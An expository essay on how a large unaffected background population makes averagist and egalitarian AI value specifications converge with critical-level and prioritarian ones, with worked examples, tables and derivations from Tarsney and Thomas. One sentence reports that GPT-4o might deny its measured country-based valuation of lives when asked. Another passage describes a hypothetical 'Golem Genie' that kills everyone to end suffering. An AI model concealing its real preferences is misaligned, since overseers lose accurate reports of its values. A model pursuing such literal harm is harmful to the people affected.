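# Whether a very large universe makes an AI's choice between averagist, egalitarian, prioritarian and totalist values matter less

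## Value specifications and the people an AI cannot affect

A value specification is a rule that ranks the outcomes an AI could bring about. Designers may write it as a formula, or the AI may learn it from human judgements during training. If the AI's choices affect how many people will ever live and how well their lives go, the rule implies an answer to the central question of population ethics, which is how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The best-known answers seem to favour very different choices. An AI that maximised total welfare would have reason to create an enormous future population, while one that maximised average welfare might do better, by its own standard, to spend the same resources on people already alive.

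Tarsney and Thomas (2024) proved in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many of the differences between these values shrink when the world contains a large enough population that a choice does not affect. Everyone who has already died belongs to that population, and so would any inhabitants of galaxies too distant to reach. Whether the proofs make the choice of an AI's values less important depends on how large the unaffected population is, how well off it is, and which theories the designer is choosing between.

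### Explicit and implicit answers

The question already arises for fairly ordinary systems. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* gives the example of software that helps a health service allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Such software trades off the life span, quality of life and fertility of many people, whether or not anyone has stated how to make those trade-offs. Britain's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life year, which gives a definite answer by weighting each year of life by its quality and adding up the results.

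An AI that learns its values from people still faces the question of how to rank populations. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any complete ranking of populations must have at least one of six consequences that most people find hard to accept. Eckersley argues that the theorem also applies to a neural network trained on human feedback, even one with no code about population, if its output amounts to a complete ranking of outcomes. The supervisors' choices between pairs of outcomes carry the same tensions into the training data. Eckersley proposes leaving gaps in the ranking, or attaching probabilities to it, so that the system treats some comparisons as unsettled. Tarsney and Thomas note that a ranking with gaps can often be represented by a set of complete rankings, in which one outcome is better than another only if every ranking in the set agrees. One can then examine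 each complete ranking separately.

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an AI evaluate outcomes by the sum Σ c·w, where w is the wellbeing of each human, animal or artificial being, and c, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of the AI's own identity (its memories, relationships and traits) that being carries. The formula gives egoism if c is 1 for the running AI and 0 for everything else, and the utilitarian sum of everyone's wellbeing if c is 1 for every sentient creature. Hendrycks favours weights in between. The proposal leaves open what wellbeing is, but it specifies that the weighted amounts are added together.

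Implicit answers are harder to identify. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined how language models trade off quantities of different goods, including numbers of lives in different countries. For each good, it fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, because both are tenfold increases. Simple addition would make the second step worth ten times the first. The researchers chose the logarithmic form, so the fit is weak evidence about the precise shape of the models' values, but it is better evidence that the models have exchange rates at all. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, though it might deny any such preference when asked directly.

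Hospital software mostly shifts care among people who already exist. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the opposite extreme, a "Golem Genie" that enforces a single moral theory literally and permanently throughout the universe. If told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone, since that would end human suffering. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind able to feel pleasure. In both cases the genie gets its result by changing who exists. Its literalness fits a machine programmed with a one-sentence theory better than one trained on many human judgements, but the point about its power applies to both. Any system that can determine how many beings exist acts on some view of how to combine the value of different lives, even if that view is only a pattern in its choices.

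### How the main theories add up lives

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The axiologies discussed here rank outcomes only by how many lives there are at each level of welfare, so it makes no difference who lives a life, or when or where. A life's welfare is a number that measures how well the whole life goes for the being who lives it. The number is positive if the life is worth living, negative if it is worse than nothing, and zero if it is neither. A welfare subject is any being whose life can go well or badly for it, so animals may count as well as people.

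Totalism values an outcome X by adding up the welfare w of every life in it, V(X) = Σ w. Its best-known difficulty is that it implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount c from the welfare w of each life and sum the results, so V(X) = Σ (w − c). An extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds c. Totalism is the special case in which c is zero. If c is positive, the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow, because adding lives barely worth living makes the outcome worse.

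Prioritarianism gives a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. Its formula is V(X) = Σ f(w), where w is a person's welfare and f rises with w at a decreasing rate, as the square root does. Only the recipient's absolute level of welfare affects this weight, so helping someone at welfare 4 is worth the same whether everybody else is at 4 or at 400.

Averagism divides total welfare by the number of lives, written |X|, so that V(X) = Σ w / |X|. Variable value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between averagism and totalism. In their simplest form, they multiply average welfare by a function of population size, V(X) = (average welfare) × g(|X|), where g grows with the population but never passes some ceiling. Such a view behaves like totalism while g grows almost in proportion to the population, and like averagism once g is close to its ceiling.

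Egalitarian views come in two main forms. One subtracts a penalty for inequality. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, the value of an outcome is its total welfare minus α × |X| × MD(X), where |X| is the population size and MD is the mean absolute difference, the average gap in welfare over all pairs of people, including each person paired with herself. The constant α, between 0 and ½, sets how much inequality matters. With a larger α, making a well-off person better off could make the whole outcome worse. The other form ranks people from worst off to best off and gives less weight to those ranked higher: V(X) = f(1)·X₁ + f(2)·X₂ + …, where X₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, X₂ that of the next, and the weights f never increase. Unlike prioritarianism, both forms make the importance of one person's welfare depend on how other people are doing.

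An example with three possible people, Ann, Ben and Cleo, is enough to distinguish these theories. In outcome A, only Ann and Ben exist, each at welfare 36. In outcome B, all three exist, at welfare 64, 16 and 4 respectively. In outcome C, all three exist, each at welfare 25.

| View | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 72 | 84 | 75 | B, C, A |
| Critical-level view, c = 8 | 56 | 60 | 51 | B, A, C |
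| Prioritarianism, f(w) = √w | 12 | 14 | 15 | C, B, A |
| Averagism | 36 | 28 | 25 | A, B, C |
| Egalitarianism, inequality penalty, α = ¼ | 72 | 64 | 75 | C, A, B |
| Egalitarianism, rank weights ½, ¼, ⅛ | 27 | 14 | 21.9 | A, C, B |

Three outcomes can be ranked in six strict orders, and each row gives a different one. The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The critical level of 8 subtracts 24 from the totals of the three-person outcomes and 16 from that of the two-person outcome, which moves A above C. The inequality penalty in B comes from gaps of 48, 60 and 12, which average 26⅔ over all nine pairings. Multiplying that average by three people and by a quarter gives a penalty of 20, which lowers B's total from 84 to 64. Variable value views have no row because their order depends on g. With g(n) = n/(n + 1), which flattens quickly, the order matches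 the averagist row. With g(n) = n/(n + 10), which flattens slowly, it matches the critical-level row. Other settings would also change the order in some of the other rows, and a designer who had settled on prioritarianism, say, would still have to choose the function f.

### Additive values and the background population

Under totalism, critical-level views and prioritarianism, the value of an outcome is a sum of amounts, one for each life, and each amount depends only on that life's welfare. Tarsney and Thomas call such axiologies additively separable, or additive for short. An additive axiology has a value function of the form V(X) = Σ f(w), where w is the welfare of each life in outcome X and f is some function.

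A closely related property is separability, which lets a decision-maker ignore populations that its choice doesn't affect. Suppose a decision-maker is choosing between populations X and Y, and a third population Z exists either way. An axiology is separable if, whatever Z contains, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Every additive axiology is separable, because Z contributes the same amount to both sides and cancels out. The converse can fail, since a view that gives infinite priority to the worse off may be separable even though no sum of ordinary numbers represents it. Apart from that extreme case, the two properties go together in the theories defined above.

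The example of Ann, Ben and Cleo shows that averagism is not separable. Taken alone, outcome A has a higher average than outcome B, 36 against 28. If five other people exist in both outcomes, all at welfare 0, the average is 72/7, or about 10.3, in A and 84/8, or 10.5, in B. Averagism now ranks B above A, although nothing has changed for Ann, Ben or Cleo. The extra life in B, at welfare 25, lowers the average when there are no bystanders but raises it when these five are included. Egalitarian views also depend on bystanders, since a new life at welfare 25 may widen inequality in one population and narrow it in another.

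The bystanders form the background population, and the lives that differ between the options form the foreground population. Tarsney and Thomas define the background Z exactly. If Xᵢ(w) is the number of lives at welfare level w in option i, then Z(w) = minᵢ Xᵢ(w), the number of lives guaranteed at that level whichever option is chosen. An option's foreground is what remains after subtracting Z.

The definition counts lives at each welfare level and ignores who lives them, so it does not quite match the everyday idea of an unaffected person. Ann exists in all three outcomes above, but she is in the foreground because no welfare level occurs in all three, which leaves that choice with no background. Conversely, people whose existence depends on the choice can be in the background, and this mismatch matters more. Parfit pointed out that our choices can determine which people exist later, since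 changing when and with whom people have children changes which children they have. Suppose that one policy leads to 900 lives at welfare 5 and 100 at welfare 7, that another leads to 850 at 5 and 150 at 7, and that no individual exists under both. Everyone's existence then depends on the choice of policy, but 850 lives at 5 and 100 at 7 occur under both policies, so those 950 lives are background. The foreground is the other 50 lives, which are at welfare 5 under the first policy and at 7 under the second.

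An AI's background population can therefore be larger than the set of beings beyond its reach. It always includes past humans and animals, and it would include any aliens in regions that no signal from Earth will ever reach. It also includes future beings, to the extent that the AI's options all leave the same number of lives at each welfare level. An AI with additive values can ignore the whole background population, but one with averagist or egalitarian values cannot, at least in principle, because the best option may depend on how many beings are in it and how well off they are.

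### How much seems to hang on the choice

*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton 2009) is an early statement of the view that an AI's exact axiology matters a great deal. Some researchers in machine ethics had suggested consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, as an organising principle for artificial moral agents. *Which consequentialism?* replies that the family has many "free variables", settings on which people's intuitions conflict. A designer must decide how to weigh pleasures against pains, what counts as a preference, whether satisfying a preference matters if the person never finds out, how to compare welfare between individuals, and whether to sum or average it.

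Human consequentialists who disagree about theory tend to recommend roughly similar conduct, but Shulman and colleagues argued that this does not show that machines built on the different theories would behave alike. Drawing on moral psychology, they held that people reach moral verdicts largely through unconscious intuition and produce the theoretical justification afterwards. If so, human utilitarians agree in practice because they share intuitions that their formulas leave out. Two machines that implemented only their different formulas would lack the shared intuitions that keep human conduct similar. *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (2009), a companion paper by the same three authors, adds that agents with human-level or greater capabilities could have very large effects, and that one cannot assume their designs will develop incrementally within a society of humans.

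Their argument applies most strongly to machines programmed with an explicit theory. A system that learns from human judgements picks up some of the missing intuitions, along with their inconsistencies, so it might behave more as people expect. This is less reassuring for choices about vast numbers of future beings, because people have little experience from which to give the system examples. Even if human theorists agree about everyday cases, that is poor evidence about what their theories imply at that scale.

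Tarsney and Thomas give a case in which the choice between summing and averaging welfare can determine which option is better. Ten billion people exist, all at welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2. Another leaves them as they are and creates n new people at welfare 1.5. For now, we assume that there is no one else anywhere, past or future.

On totalism, helping the existing people adds 10 billion units of welfare and creating n new people adds 1.5n, so creating people is better once n passes about 6.7 billion. On averagism, helping the existing people yields an average of 2, while creating new people yields (10¹⁰ + 1.5n)/(10¹⁰ + n). That average approaches 1.5 as n grows but never reaches it, so helping the existing people is better however large n is. Tarsney, in a talk also titled *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, set n at 10³², in line with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's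 estimate of how many human lives a civilisation could support if it settled much of the accessible universe. At that size, creating the new people is about 10²² times as valuable as helping the existing ones on totalism, and half as valuable on averagism.

Like totalism, prioritarianism with a square-root weighting favours the second option when n is large enough. Its threshold is lower than totalism's, at about 3.4 billion, because it discounts the gain from 1 to 2 more than it discounts a whole new life. A critical-level view with c = 2 counts each new life as a loss of half a unit, so creating 10³² of them would be a disaster. Totalists and critical-level theorists can therefore disagree about whether the second option is wonderful or terrible, but on both views the stakes grow in proportion to n. The egalitarian verdict depends on how the theory penalises inequality. If the penalty is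 subtracted from the total, as in the formula above, it can never exceed α × 10¹⁰ in this case, however large n is, so the theory agrees with totalism when n is large enough. If the penalty is subtracted from the average, the theory agrees with averagism.

An AI that controlled enough resources might face a choice roughly like this one. Tarsney and Thomas treat the case as a simplified version of what they consider arguably the most important practical question in population ethics: how much weight to give the long-term survival of a civilisation that could support very many good lives, against the welfare of the people alive now. With these numbers, a totalist AI and an averagist AI would make opposite choices, and no better estimate of n would make them agree.

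However, the assumption that nobody else exists is false. Humans and animals lived before the present ten billion people, and there may be life elsewhere. Five bystanders were enough to reverse the averagist ranking of A and B, which raises the question of whether a large enough background population would remove disagreements like this one. Carl Shulman sketched an argument that it would in a 2014 blog post, saying that averagist values also place great weight on creating large future populations if there are large populations beyond our reach. Tarsney and Thomas found the post while revising their own paper and credit it with an argument "very much in the spirit of our own", though without their formal results. They circulated those results as a working paper in 2020 and published them in the philosophy journal *Ergo* in 2024. They prove that as the background population grows, averagism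 approaches a critical-level view and several forms of egalitarianism approach prioritarianism.

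## Why averagist values come to act like a form of totalism

Averagism has a critical level that varies with the population. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) define a critical level as the welfare at which an extra life leaves a population as good as before, if nobody else's welfare changes. They allow this level to depend on which population the life joins. Critical-level views set it at the same number c for every population, but under averagism it is the average welfare of the people who already exist, since adding a life above that average raises it and adding one below lowers it.

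In a small population, the critical level changes with every addition. If only Ann and Ben exist, both at welfare 36, adding a third person at 25 makes the outcome worse and lowers the critical level for a fourth person to about 32. If there are also a trillion bystanders with average welfare c, a few extra people hardly change the average. The critical level is then practically the same for every life an AI might add, so averagism acts almost like a critical-level view, which differs from it in such cases only by having a fixed level. Tarsney and Thomas prove an exact version of this claim.

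### The derivation

Let X be the foreground population of some option, let Z be a background population whose average welfare is c, and let X + Z be the population that contains both. The total welfare of Z is c|Z|, so the average of everyone together is

avg(X + Z) = (total of X + c|Z|) / (|X| + |Z|).

Subtracting c shows how far X moves the average away from the background's own level. The two terms in c|Z| cancel, which leaves

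avg(X + Z) − c = (total of X − c|X|) / (|X| + |Z|) = |X|(avg(X) − c) / (|X| + |Z|).

The numerator is the sum of w − c over the lives in X. That is exactly the value of X on the critical-level view with critical level c, which we can call v(X). Hence

avg(X + Z) = c + v(X) / (|X| + |Z|).

This holds for a background of any size. Since c is the same for every option, averagism ranks options by v(X) / (|X| + |Z|), and the critical-level view ranks them by v(X) alone. If one foreground contains two lives and another three, the denominators are 2 and 3 without a background, but 1,000,002 and 1,000,003 with a background of a million lives. Dividing every option's score by almost the same number preserves their order, unless two scores were nearly equal to begin with.

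The formula depends only on the background's average welfare, so a background with half its lives at welfare 10 and half at −10 has the same effect as one with every life at 0. If that average, c, is 0, then v(X) is the total welfare of X, and averagism approaches totalism itself. Other averages give other critical levels, some of which lead to verdicts that totalists would reject.

As the background grows, every option's effect on the average shrinks towards zero. An averagist AI still picks the option with the highest average, however small the lead, so it has no reason to become indifferent between its options or to conclude that nothing it does matters much. All the effects shrink at nearly the same rate, so their relative sizes barely change.

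### Ordinal and cardinal convergence

Tarsney and Thomas distinguish two senses in which one axiology can approach another. Both senses are relative to a type of background population, such as all populations with average welfare c. In the definitions below, V is the value function of a non-additive axiology such as averagism, and V′ is that of an additive one.

Ordinal convergence concerns rankings. The non-additive axiology converges ordinally with the additive one if, for any foreground populations X and Y, every sufficiently large background Z of the chosen type satisfies

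V′(X) > V′(Y) ⟹ V(X + Z) > V(Y + Z).

If the additive view ranks X above Y, then the non-additive view also ranks X above Y once the background population is large enough. We can then work out what the non-additive view implies by applying the additive view to the foreground and ignoring the background.

Cardinal convergence concerns how much better one outcome is than another. Take any four foreground populations X₁, Y₁, X₂ and Y₂, and any margin of error. The non-additive axiology converges cardinally with the additive one if, for every sufficiently large Z of the chosen type, the ratio

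[V(X₁ + Z) − V(Y₁ + Z)] / [V(X₂ + Z) − V(Y₂ + Z)]

lies within that margin of

[V′(X₁) − V′(Y₁)] / [V′(X₂) − V′(Y₂)],

provided that the last denominator is not zero. If totalism implies that one improvement is worth 150 times another, a view that converges cardinally with totalism will put the ratio as close to 150 as we like, given enough bystanders.

Cardinal convergence does not quite guarantee ordinal convergence. A view that valued each outcome at minus its total welfare would reverse every totalist ranking but still have the same ratios as totalism, because the minus signs cancel. Tarsney and Thomas therefore prove the two properties together.

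Their Theorem 1 is that averagism converges both ordinally and cardinally with the critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare. Multiplying the change in the average, given by the formula above, by |Z| gives v(X) × |Z| / (|X| + |Z|), which tends to v(X) as Z grows because |Z| / (|X| + |Z|) tends to 1. The gap between two options' averages, multiplied by |Z|, therefore tends to v(X) − v(Y). If that difference is positive, the gap in averages is also positive once Z is large enough, which gives ordinal convergence. The factor |Z| cancels in a ratio of two such gaps, which gives cardinal convergence.

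The theorem concerns the view that ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Philosophers discuss this view much more often than they endorse it, though Tarsney and Thomas list the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the economist John Harsanyi among its defenders. Thomas Hurka distinguished at least twelve variants in 1982, and the same argument works for many of them. It is harder to apply to versions that average only over future people, because those versions do not count the dead as background.

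### How large the background must be

A limit theorem shows that agreement comes eventually, which is little help to a designer who has one particular universe to deal with. For averagism, Tarsney and Thomas also give the exact point at which agreement begins. Suppose that the critical-level view ranks X above Y, so that v(X) > v(Y). Averagism agrees if

v(X) / (|X| + |Z|) > v(Y) / (|Y| + |Z|).

Multiply both sides by the two denominators, collect the terms that contain |Z|, and divide by v(X) − v(Y), which is positive. The condition becomes

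|Z| > (|X|v(Y) − |Y|v(X)) / (v(X) − v(Y)).

Each step also works in reverse, so averagism and the critical-level view agree about X and Y above this threshold but not at or below it.

If all the bystanders in the example with Ann, Ben and Cleo have welfare 0, v is total welfare, which is 72 for outcome A (two people), 84 for outcome B (three people) and 75 for outcome C (three people). By the formula, averagism ranks B above A when there are more than (3 × 72 − 2 × 84) / (84 − 72) = 4 bystanders. With four, the average is 12 in both outcomes, which is why five were enough to reverse the ranking earlier. Averagism ranks C above A when there are more than (3 × 72 − 2 × 75) / (75 − 72) = 22 bystanders. With 22, both averages are 3. B and C have the same number of people, so averagism and totalism rank them alike with or without bystanders. With 23 or more bystanders, averagism gives the order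 B, C, A, as totalism does.

The numerator of the threshold is positive only if Y has a higher average than X when nobody else exists. If X has both the higher critical-level value and the higher average, the two views already agree without a background population. The denominator is the margin by which the critical-level view favours X, so the narrower the margin, the larger the background population must be before averagism also favours X.

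### Ten billion people or a trillion more

The same formula applies to the earlier choice between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating n new people at welfare 1.5. Averagism favoured the first option, however large n was. In this version, n is a trillion (10¹²) and there is also a background population at welfare 0.

Helping gives a foreground of 10¹⁰ lives with a total welfare of 2 × 10¹⁰. Creating gives a foreground of 1.01 × 10¹² lives, which includes the original ten billion, with a total welfare of 1.51 × 10¹². Totalism clearly favours creating. Averagism agrees once the background exceeds

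(1.01 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹⁰ − 10¹⁰ × 1.51 × 10¹²) / (1.51 × 10¹² − 2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁹.

At that size both options give an average of about 1.49. The threshold is only about a third of the existing population and about 0.3 per cent of the number of people the AI could create, because the bystanders dilute the smaller foreground much more than the larger one. Adding 3.4 billion lives at welfare 0 to ten billion at welfare 2 lowers the average from 2 to 1.49, while adding them to a foreground of more than a trillion lowers it only from 1.495 to 1.49. Increasing n further lowers the threshold slightly, towards a third of ten billion. For comparison, Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at around 10¹¹, though nobody knows whether their average welfare was near zero.

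Averagist and totalist rankings of the two options match at a much smaller background size than their measures of the stakes do. The table shows both options for several background sizes. Its last column divides the gain from creating by the gain from helping, each measured against doing nothing.

| Background lives, all at welfare 0 | Average after helping | Average after creating | Gain from creating ÷ gain from helping |
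|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.495 | 0.5 |
| 3.4 × 10⁹ | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 10¹² | 0.020 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 149 |

On totalism, creating the trillion people is 150 times as good as helping the existing people, however many bystanders there are. Even with ten billion bystanders, an averagist AI would choose to create the trillion people, but it would count this as only twice as good as helping. The difference matters when the AI has to take risks. Suppose it maximises expected value, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability, and it can either help the existing people for certain or take a gamble that might create the new ones and otherwise changes nothing. With ten billion bystanders, the averagist AI would prefer the gamble only if its chance of success were above about one half. With a trillion bystanders, that threshold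 would fall to about 1 in 75, compared with 1 in 150 for a totalist AI.

If the background is k times as large as the largest foreground, the denominators |X| + |Z| differ between options by at most one part in k. The derivation therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the ratio is within about one part in k of the totalist figure. Here, a background of 10¹⁴ is about a hundred times as large as the bigger foreground, and the ratio is within one per cent of the totalist figure.

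### Two weaknesses in the definition

Tarsney and Thomas describe their notion of convergence as fairly weak in two respects. One is that how large the background has to be can depend on X and Y, the options being compared. Under the theorem, each pair of options has a background that is large enough for it, but no single background is large enough for every pair.

Averagism needs a larger background population to agree with totalism when the choice is close. At n = 7 billion, just past the point where totalism begins to favour creating people, the two views agree only if the background contains at least 270 billion lives at welfare 0. At n = 6.67 billion, the threshold is about 27 trillion, and it grows without limit as n approaches the point where totalism is indifferent. Multiplying the size of both foregrounds by a thousand also multiplies the threshold by a thousand, so a background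 that is large enough for hospital policy may be far too small for decisions about settling other galaxies.

A designer therefore could not replace an averagist value specification with a critical-level one and expect identical behaviour in every possible situation. But if the list of options is finite, a large enough background population makes the two views agree on every pair that the critical-level view does not rank as equal. Each such pair has its own threshold, and the background population is large enough if it exceeds the highest of these.

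The other weakness is that ordinal convergence requires averagism to agree with the additive view only where the additive view ranks one option above the other. Where the additive view ranks two options equally, the theorem leaves open how averagism ranks them. Suppose we can create either two people at welfare 36 or three people at welfare 24, against a background of |Z| bystanders at welfare 0. Totalism ranks the options equally, because each adds a total of 72. Average welfare would be 72 / (2 + |Z|) with the two people and 72 / (3 + |Z|) with the three, so averagism favours the two however many bystanders there are. If both totals were −72, it would favour the three.

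With a million bystanders, the gap between the two averages is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, and as more are added it keeps shrinking relative to the gaps between options that totalism does not rank as equal. An AI with strictly averagist values would still act on this tiny gap if the options did not differ in any other way. Tarsney and Thomas defend the one-way definition by arguing that a view can approach a tie from either side, ranking X very slightly above Y or very slightly below it.

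The definition has an odd consequence, which they point out. Every axiology converges ordinally with a trivial one on which no population is better than any other, because the trivial view has no rankings to contradict. A convergence result is therefore only as informative as the additive view it involves. This matters little for averagism, because critical-level views rank any two populations unless their values are exactly equal.

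### Variable value views

Variable value views, which multiply average welfare by a function g of population size, reach the same limit less directly. Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983) started from the judgement that adding people has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from the effects on those who already exist. As Bossert and colleagues recount, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng fully specified such a view in 1986. Variable value views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if g has a ceiling. Once g is close to that ceiling, even doubling the population barely raises g, so these views act like averagism at large population sizes.

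The connection is easy to see if g(n) = n / (n + k) for some constant k. The value of a population is then its total welfare divided by |X| + k, so this variable value view is averagism applied to the population plus k imaginary people at welfare 0. This explains the earlier results for Ann, Ben and Cleo. With k = 1, which is below the threshold of 4 bystanders, the order was the averagist A, B, C. With k = 10, which is between the thresholds of 4 and 22, B moved ahead of A but C did not.

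Theorem 2 covers a broader family, V(X) = f(avg(X)) × g(|X|), in which f is a smooth function that always rises with average welfare. It states that all these views converge, ordinally and cardinally, with the critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average. The proof splits the effect of adding X to Z into an effect through size and an effect through the average:

V(X + Z) − V(Z) = f(avg(X + Z)) × [g(|X| + |Z|) − g(|Z|)] + [f(avg(X + Z)) − f(c)] × g(|Z|).

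As before, we multiply by |Z| and let Z grow, and the size effect disappears. The function g flattens as it rises, so it cannot rise more steeply over the newly added lives than it did, on average, over the second half of Z. Therefore |Z| × [g(|X| + |Z|) − g(|Z|)] is at most about 2|X| × [g(|Z|) − g(|Z|/2)]. Both terms in the last bracket approach the same ceiling, so their difference goes to zero.

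The effect through the average remains. Adding X moves the average away from c by v(X) / (|X| + |Z|), and f changes by about f′(c) times that amount, where f′(c) is the slope of f at c. As |Z| grows, this effect multiplied by |Z| tends to f′(c) × L × v(X), where L is the ceiling of g. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the rankings and ratios in the limit are those of v. This requires a positive slope at c. A function that always rises can still be flat at a single point, as w³ is at zero, so a background whose average fell exactly on such a point would be an exception.

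No single threshold works for all variable value views, since the family places no limit on how slowly g approaches its ceiling. Suppose that the background's average is 1 and that an AI could add a life at welfare 0.5. Adding it is an improvement according to totalism but makes things worse according to the critical-level view with c = 1. With g(n) = n / (n + k), the critical level is |Z| / (|Z| + k), which reaches 0.5 only when the background has k members. One such theory might set k at a million and another at 10⁶⁰. However large the actual background is, some variable value views will still act like totalism.

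Simple variable value theories use the average without applying a function f to it. Tarsney and Thomas prove that all these theories rank one population above another whenever totalism and averagism both do. So wherever totalism and the critical-level view favour the same option, the averagist threshold also applies to these theories. With a background population at welfare 0, totalism and the critical-level view are the same, and 3.4 billion bystanders are enough to make every simple variable value theory favour creating the trillion people.

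Including f narrows the guarantee. It now holds only if the favoured population is at least as large as the other and has the higher average, and if f assigns that average a value of zero or more. Creating the trillion people meets the first two conditions once the background passes the same threshold, and it meets the third unless f assigns a negative value to a positive average.

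## What happens to egalitarian values

Under averagism, a large background population affects an AI's choices only through its average welfare. Under egalitarian values, the distribution of that welfare also matters. If everyone in the background is at welfare 5, a new life at 5 matches everyone. If half are at 0 and half at 10, the average is still 5, but the same new life is five units away from everyone. In their theorems about egalitarianism, Tarsney and Thomas therefore let the background population grow while holding fixed its distribution D, the proportion of its lives at each welfare level.

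### Penalties and ranks

Two-factor egalitarian views subtract a penalty for inequality, while rank-discounted views weight people by rank. The two kinds can rank outcomes identically when the number of people is fixed. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak gives three people at welfare 100, 200 and 300 weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which makes the distribution worth about 156. Subtracting half the mean absolute difference from the average of 200 gives the same figure. Buchak holds that the reasons still differ. A two-factor view treats inequality as bad in itself, whereas on Buchak's view only individuals' welfare has value, and the welfare of the relatively worse off counts for more in the whole. Tarsney and Thomas mention another attraction of rank weights. Two-factor views imply that making the best-off person worse off is good in one way even when nobody gains, and even if the penalty is too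 mild for this ever to make the outcome better overall. Rank weights do not imply this.

A change in one person's welfare can change the ratio between two other people's rank weights. In Buchak's example, the worst-off person's welfare has five times the weight of the best-off person's. If the person in the middle becomes the best-off, the ratio between the other two people's weights falls to five to three, although their own welfare hasn't changed.

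### One more life among a trillion

Suppose an AI adds one life to a background of a trillion. The proportion of lives at each welfare level shifts by about one part in a trillion, and inequality changes by a tiny amount that depends on where the new life falls in the background distribution D. A second new life joins almost the same distribution. The welfare gap between the two new lives also affects inequality, but it is only one of trillions of such gaps. The new lives' effects on inequality therefore add up, and each effect depends only on that life's own welfare, as in an additive view.

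Theorem 3 makes this exact. A two-factor view with value function V converges, both in its rankings and in the relative sizes of its differences, with the additive view whose function f is

f(w) = lim [V(D + t·1_w) − V(D)] / t as t shrinks to 0,

where 1_w stands for one life at welfare w. In words, f(w) is the rate at which value changes as we mix a trace of lives at level w into the background.

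The theorem assumes that inequality depends only on the proportion of people at each welfare level and varies smoothly with those proportions. Tarsney and Thomas know of no proposed measure that isn't smooth in this sense. The gap between the best-off and worst-off person would not be, since adding one person worse off than everyone else widens it by the same amount whether there are ten other people or ten trillion. The theorem also assumes that the penalty for inequality is either proportional to population size and subtracted from total welfare, or independent of population size and subtracted from average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas regard this second assumption as the more substantial one.

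If the egalitarian view always counts raising someone's welfare as an improvement, f never falls as w rises. If the view also never counts a transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one as making things worse, provided the first person remains better off, f never gets steeper as w rises. An additive view with both features is prioritarian, at least in the weak sense that it never gives a gain less weight because its recipient is worse off.

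With a large background population, it matters less whether an egalitarian view subtracts its inequality penalty from total or average welfare. For the same measure of inequality, the functions f that the proof gives for the two versions differ only by a constant. The two versions therefore agree about how to distribute welfare among a given number of people, and disagree only about how good a life must be for adding it to be an improvement.

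### The average gap as a penalty

Tarsney and Thomas apply the theorem to the earlier penalty based on the mean absolute difference, α × |X| × MD(X), subtracted from total welfare. Let the background have N lives and the foreground n, and write MD(w, D) for the average distance between w and the welfare levels in D. The sum of the gaps over all pairs, counting each pair in both directions, is

N² × MD(D) + 2N × ΣMD(w, D) + (gaps within the foreground),

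where the middle sum runs over the lives in the foreground. The penalty is α times this, divided by N + n. The last term stays the same size as N grows, so after the division it vanishes. The middle term tends to 2ΣMD(w, D), and the first tends to the background's own N × MD(D) minus n × MD(D), because the new lives dilute the existing inequality. Leaving out the penalty that the background would incur anyway, each new life at welfare w contributes

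f(w) = w − 2α × MD(w, D) + α × MD(D).

This is Theorem 4. Suppose α = ¼, and half the background lives have welfare 0 and half have welfare 10, so that MD(D) is 5. For a life with welfare w between 0 and 10, MD(w, D) is also 5, and f(w) = w − 1.25. Below 0, f(w) = 1.5w − 1.25, and above 10, f(w) = 0.5w + 3.75. A unit of welfare therefore counts for 1.5 if it goes to someone below 0, for 1 between 0 and 10, and for 0.5 above 10. Adding a life is an improvement if its welfare exceeds 1.25.

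In the example with Ann, Ben and Cleo, this view ranked C (three people at 25) first and B (people at 64, 16 and 4) last when there was no background. With the half-and-half background, adding up f gives 50.25 for B, 48.75 for C and 43.5 for A (two people at 36), so the most unequal outcome now comes first. The exact formula gives the same order with more than 22 bystanders. The gap between Ann at 64 and Ben at 16 now hardly matters, because both are above everyone in the background and every unit above 10 has the same weight. Moving one unit from Ann to Ben is still an improvement, but it is worth only 1/(N + 3) of a unit, so with a million bystanders, equality between them serves only to break ties.

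### Where the priority comes from

In this case the weight of a unit of welfare, which is the slope of f, has a simple form. For someone at level w it equals

1 + 2α × (share of the background above w − share below w).

For setting this weight, a person counts as badly off only in comparison with the background. In the table, α stays at ¼ and the bystanders change.

| Background | Weight of a unit at −5 | at 5 | at 15 | A new life is an improvement above |
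|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nine-tenths at 0, one-tenth at 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| All at 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.33 |

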